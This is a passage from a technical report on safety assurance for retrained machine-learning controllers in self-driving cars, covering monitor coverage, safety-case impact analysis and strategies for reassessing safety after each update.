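Such confidence is plausible for a self-driving crane in a factory, where a simple monitor may be enough, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for cars in city traffic. For such cars, P can instead be confidence in a very low accident rate, as long as the period ahead is short. At 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, the last stage in the table would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk.

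The calculation assumes that the accident probability stays the same, so the count of safe hours returns to zero after retraining unless the maker can show that the new pair is no worse than the old one. Bishop and colleagues also warn that attempts to repair a learned system may make its failure rate fluctuate without trending downward.

Waymo releases a retrained model only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. That risk depends on the whole car, so at least some of the evidence has to come from running the new model with its validation layer.

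### Safety cases that track changes

After the tests, the maker has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software to help with this. Each claim has links to the models and results that support it, and an estimate of the cost of producing that evidence again. When something changes, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking into account cost and importance to safety. A claim can also reopen during operation, for instance if confidence in it falls below 95%.

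So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works at design time. It automatically rewrites sections of the safety case when certain formal specifications or results change. They demonstrate it on a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. A simple safety controller slows the robot when the dose exceeds one threshold and stops it when the dose exceeds a higher one. The controller ignores commands from the navigation system that would override either action.

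If engineers replaced the robot's navigation system with a retrained one, they could keep the claim that the robot stops above the second threshold, provided the sensor and the brakes still worked as before. They would have to reopen any claim about how often it reaches that threshold, because the new navigation system might choose routes closer to the radiation source. The same distinction applies to claims about a car's monitor:

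| Claim | Status after the controller is retrained |
|---|---|
| The monitor prevents 90% of the controller's hazards | Uncertain until testers measure the new pair |
| The monitor prevents 95% of hazards straight ahead | Uncertain, because the new controller may cause different hazards of this type |
| Whatever the controller does, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle ahead | Valid if the assumptions of the proof still hold |
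| The monitor contains a dangerous fault with probability at most 10⁻³ | Valid if the assessor considered everything a controller might do |

A maker can therefore mark an ordinary coverage claim as unaffected only after showing that the new controller gives the monitor the same hazards to deal with, which takes much of the work that the mark was meant to save. If engineers linked the coverage figure only to the monitor's code and its old test results, the software will still report the claim as valid after the controller is retrained, because retraining changes neither. The engineers have to link the figure to the controller's version as well. Otherwise the safety case relies on premise 2, that coverage belongs to the monitor alone, even if nobody has written it down.

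*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) analyses changes across a family of related products at once, with a group of medical devices as the example. This approach could suit a carmaker that puts one controller into several models with different monitors, since an update might be harmless in one model and dangerous in another.

Murphy and colleagues also use argument templates whose logic a computer can check. One template splits a claim about a set of cases into claims about smaller groups, and it is sound only if the groups together contain every case. A safety case that treats coverage separately for each type of hazard has this form. If retraining produces a hazard outside the listed types, the claims about each type may still be true, but the overall conclusion no longer follows from them.

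Impact analysis can also flag too many claims for review. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that current methods tend to be too pessimistic and that most safety-case maintenance is still manual and expensive. If every retraining reopens every claim, the software saves little work, and engineers may start closing claims without examining them.

### Full, partial and triggered reassessment

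Makers can repeat all of this work after each update or only some of it.

| Approach | What the maker repeats | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All joint tests, in all scenarios | Cost, and hazards that are missing from the simulator and rare on the road |
| Partial | Joint tests in situations the update is likely to affect, plus a random sample of others | New failures in situations that nobody expected to change |
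| Triggered | Tests of the controller alone, with joint tests only if an indicator crosses a limit | A loss of coverage that does not move the indicator |

Partial reassessment needs evidence organised by situation. *CUBICS* (2026) provides a statistical basis for this by estimating a separate failure probability for each driving situation and updating it as results arrive. A manufacturer that retrained a controller on left turns could discard the old estimates for left turns and keep those for motorway driving for the time being.

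Retraining can cause failures in situations very different from those it targets, so the maker also needs the random sample. If a sample of 3,000 other situations produces no new accident, the maker can be 95% confident that at most about one in 1,000 such situations would. A test of this size would reveal widespread damage. But if the car meets one such situation an hour, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 10⁻³ accidents per hour, ten thousand times the target.

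How well triggered reassessment works depends on the choice of indicator. In the 2022 experiment, a rule that required joint tests whenever the controller's hazard rate rose would have missed the update from C2 to C5, because the rate fell by 42% at the default traffic level. A rule that required them after any large change would have covered that update. It would also have required joint tests after the update from C1 to C2, when coverage stayed the same, but a needless test does much less harm than a missed fall in coverage.

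Methods that assess the ML component alone can supply indicators. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how likely a classifier is to misclassify a random input, by combining how often different inputs occur in operation with how stable the classifier's answers are when an input changes slightly. The estimate does not include the monitor, so a lower error probability cannot show that the pair has improved. A breakdown of the controller's hazards by type would be a more useful trigger. In the invented example, type B rose from a tenth of all hazards to two thirds, which would have warned the maker before any joint test.

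Accidents on the road happen too late to be the trigger. A version with ten times the target rate would cause an accident in the example fleet about once every three months, and by then the maker would have released several newer versions.

A maker could instead run a small joint test after every update and reserve the full procedure for when that test shows a problem. With 1,000 simulated hazards for each version, a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% would raise the number of misses from about 100 to 150, which is clearly too large a rise to be chance. A small test can therefore detect a meaningful drop in a mediocre monitor's coverage. With a very good monitor, a fall from 99.9% to 99.8% would typically add only one miss, which the maker could not distinguish from chance.
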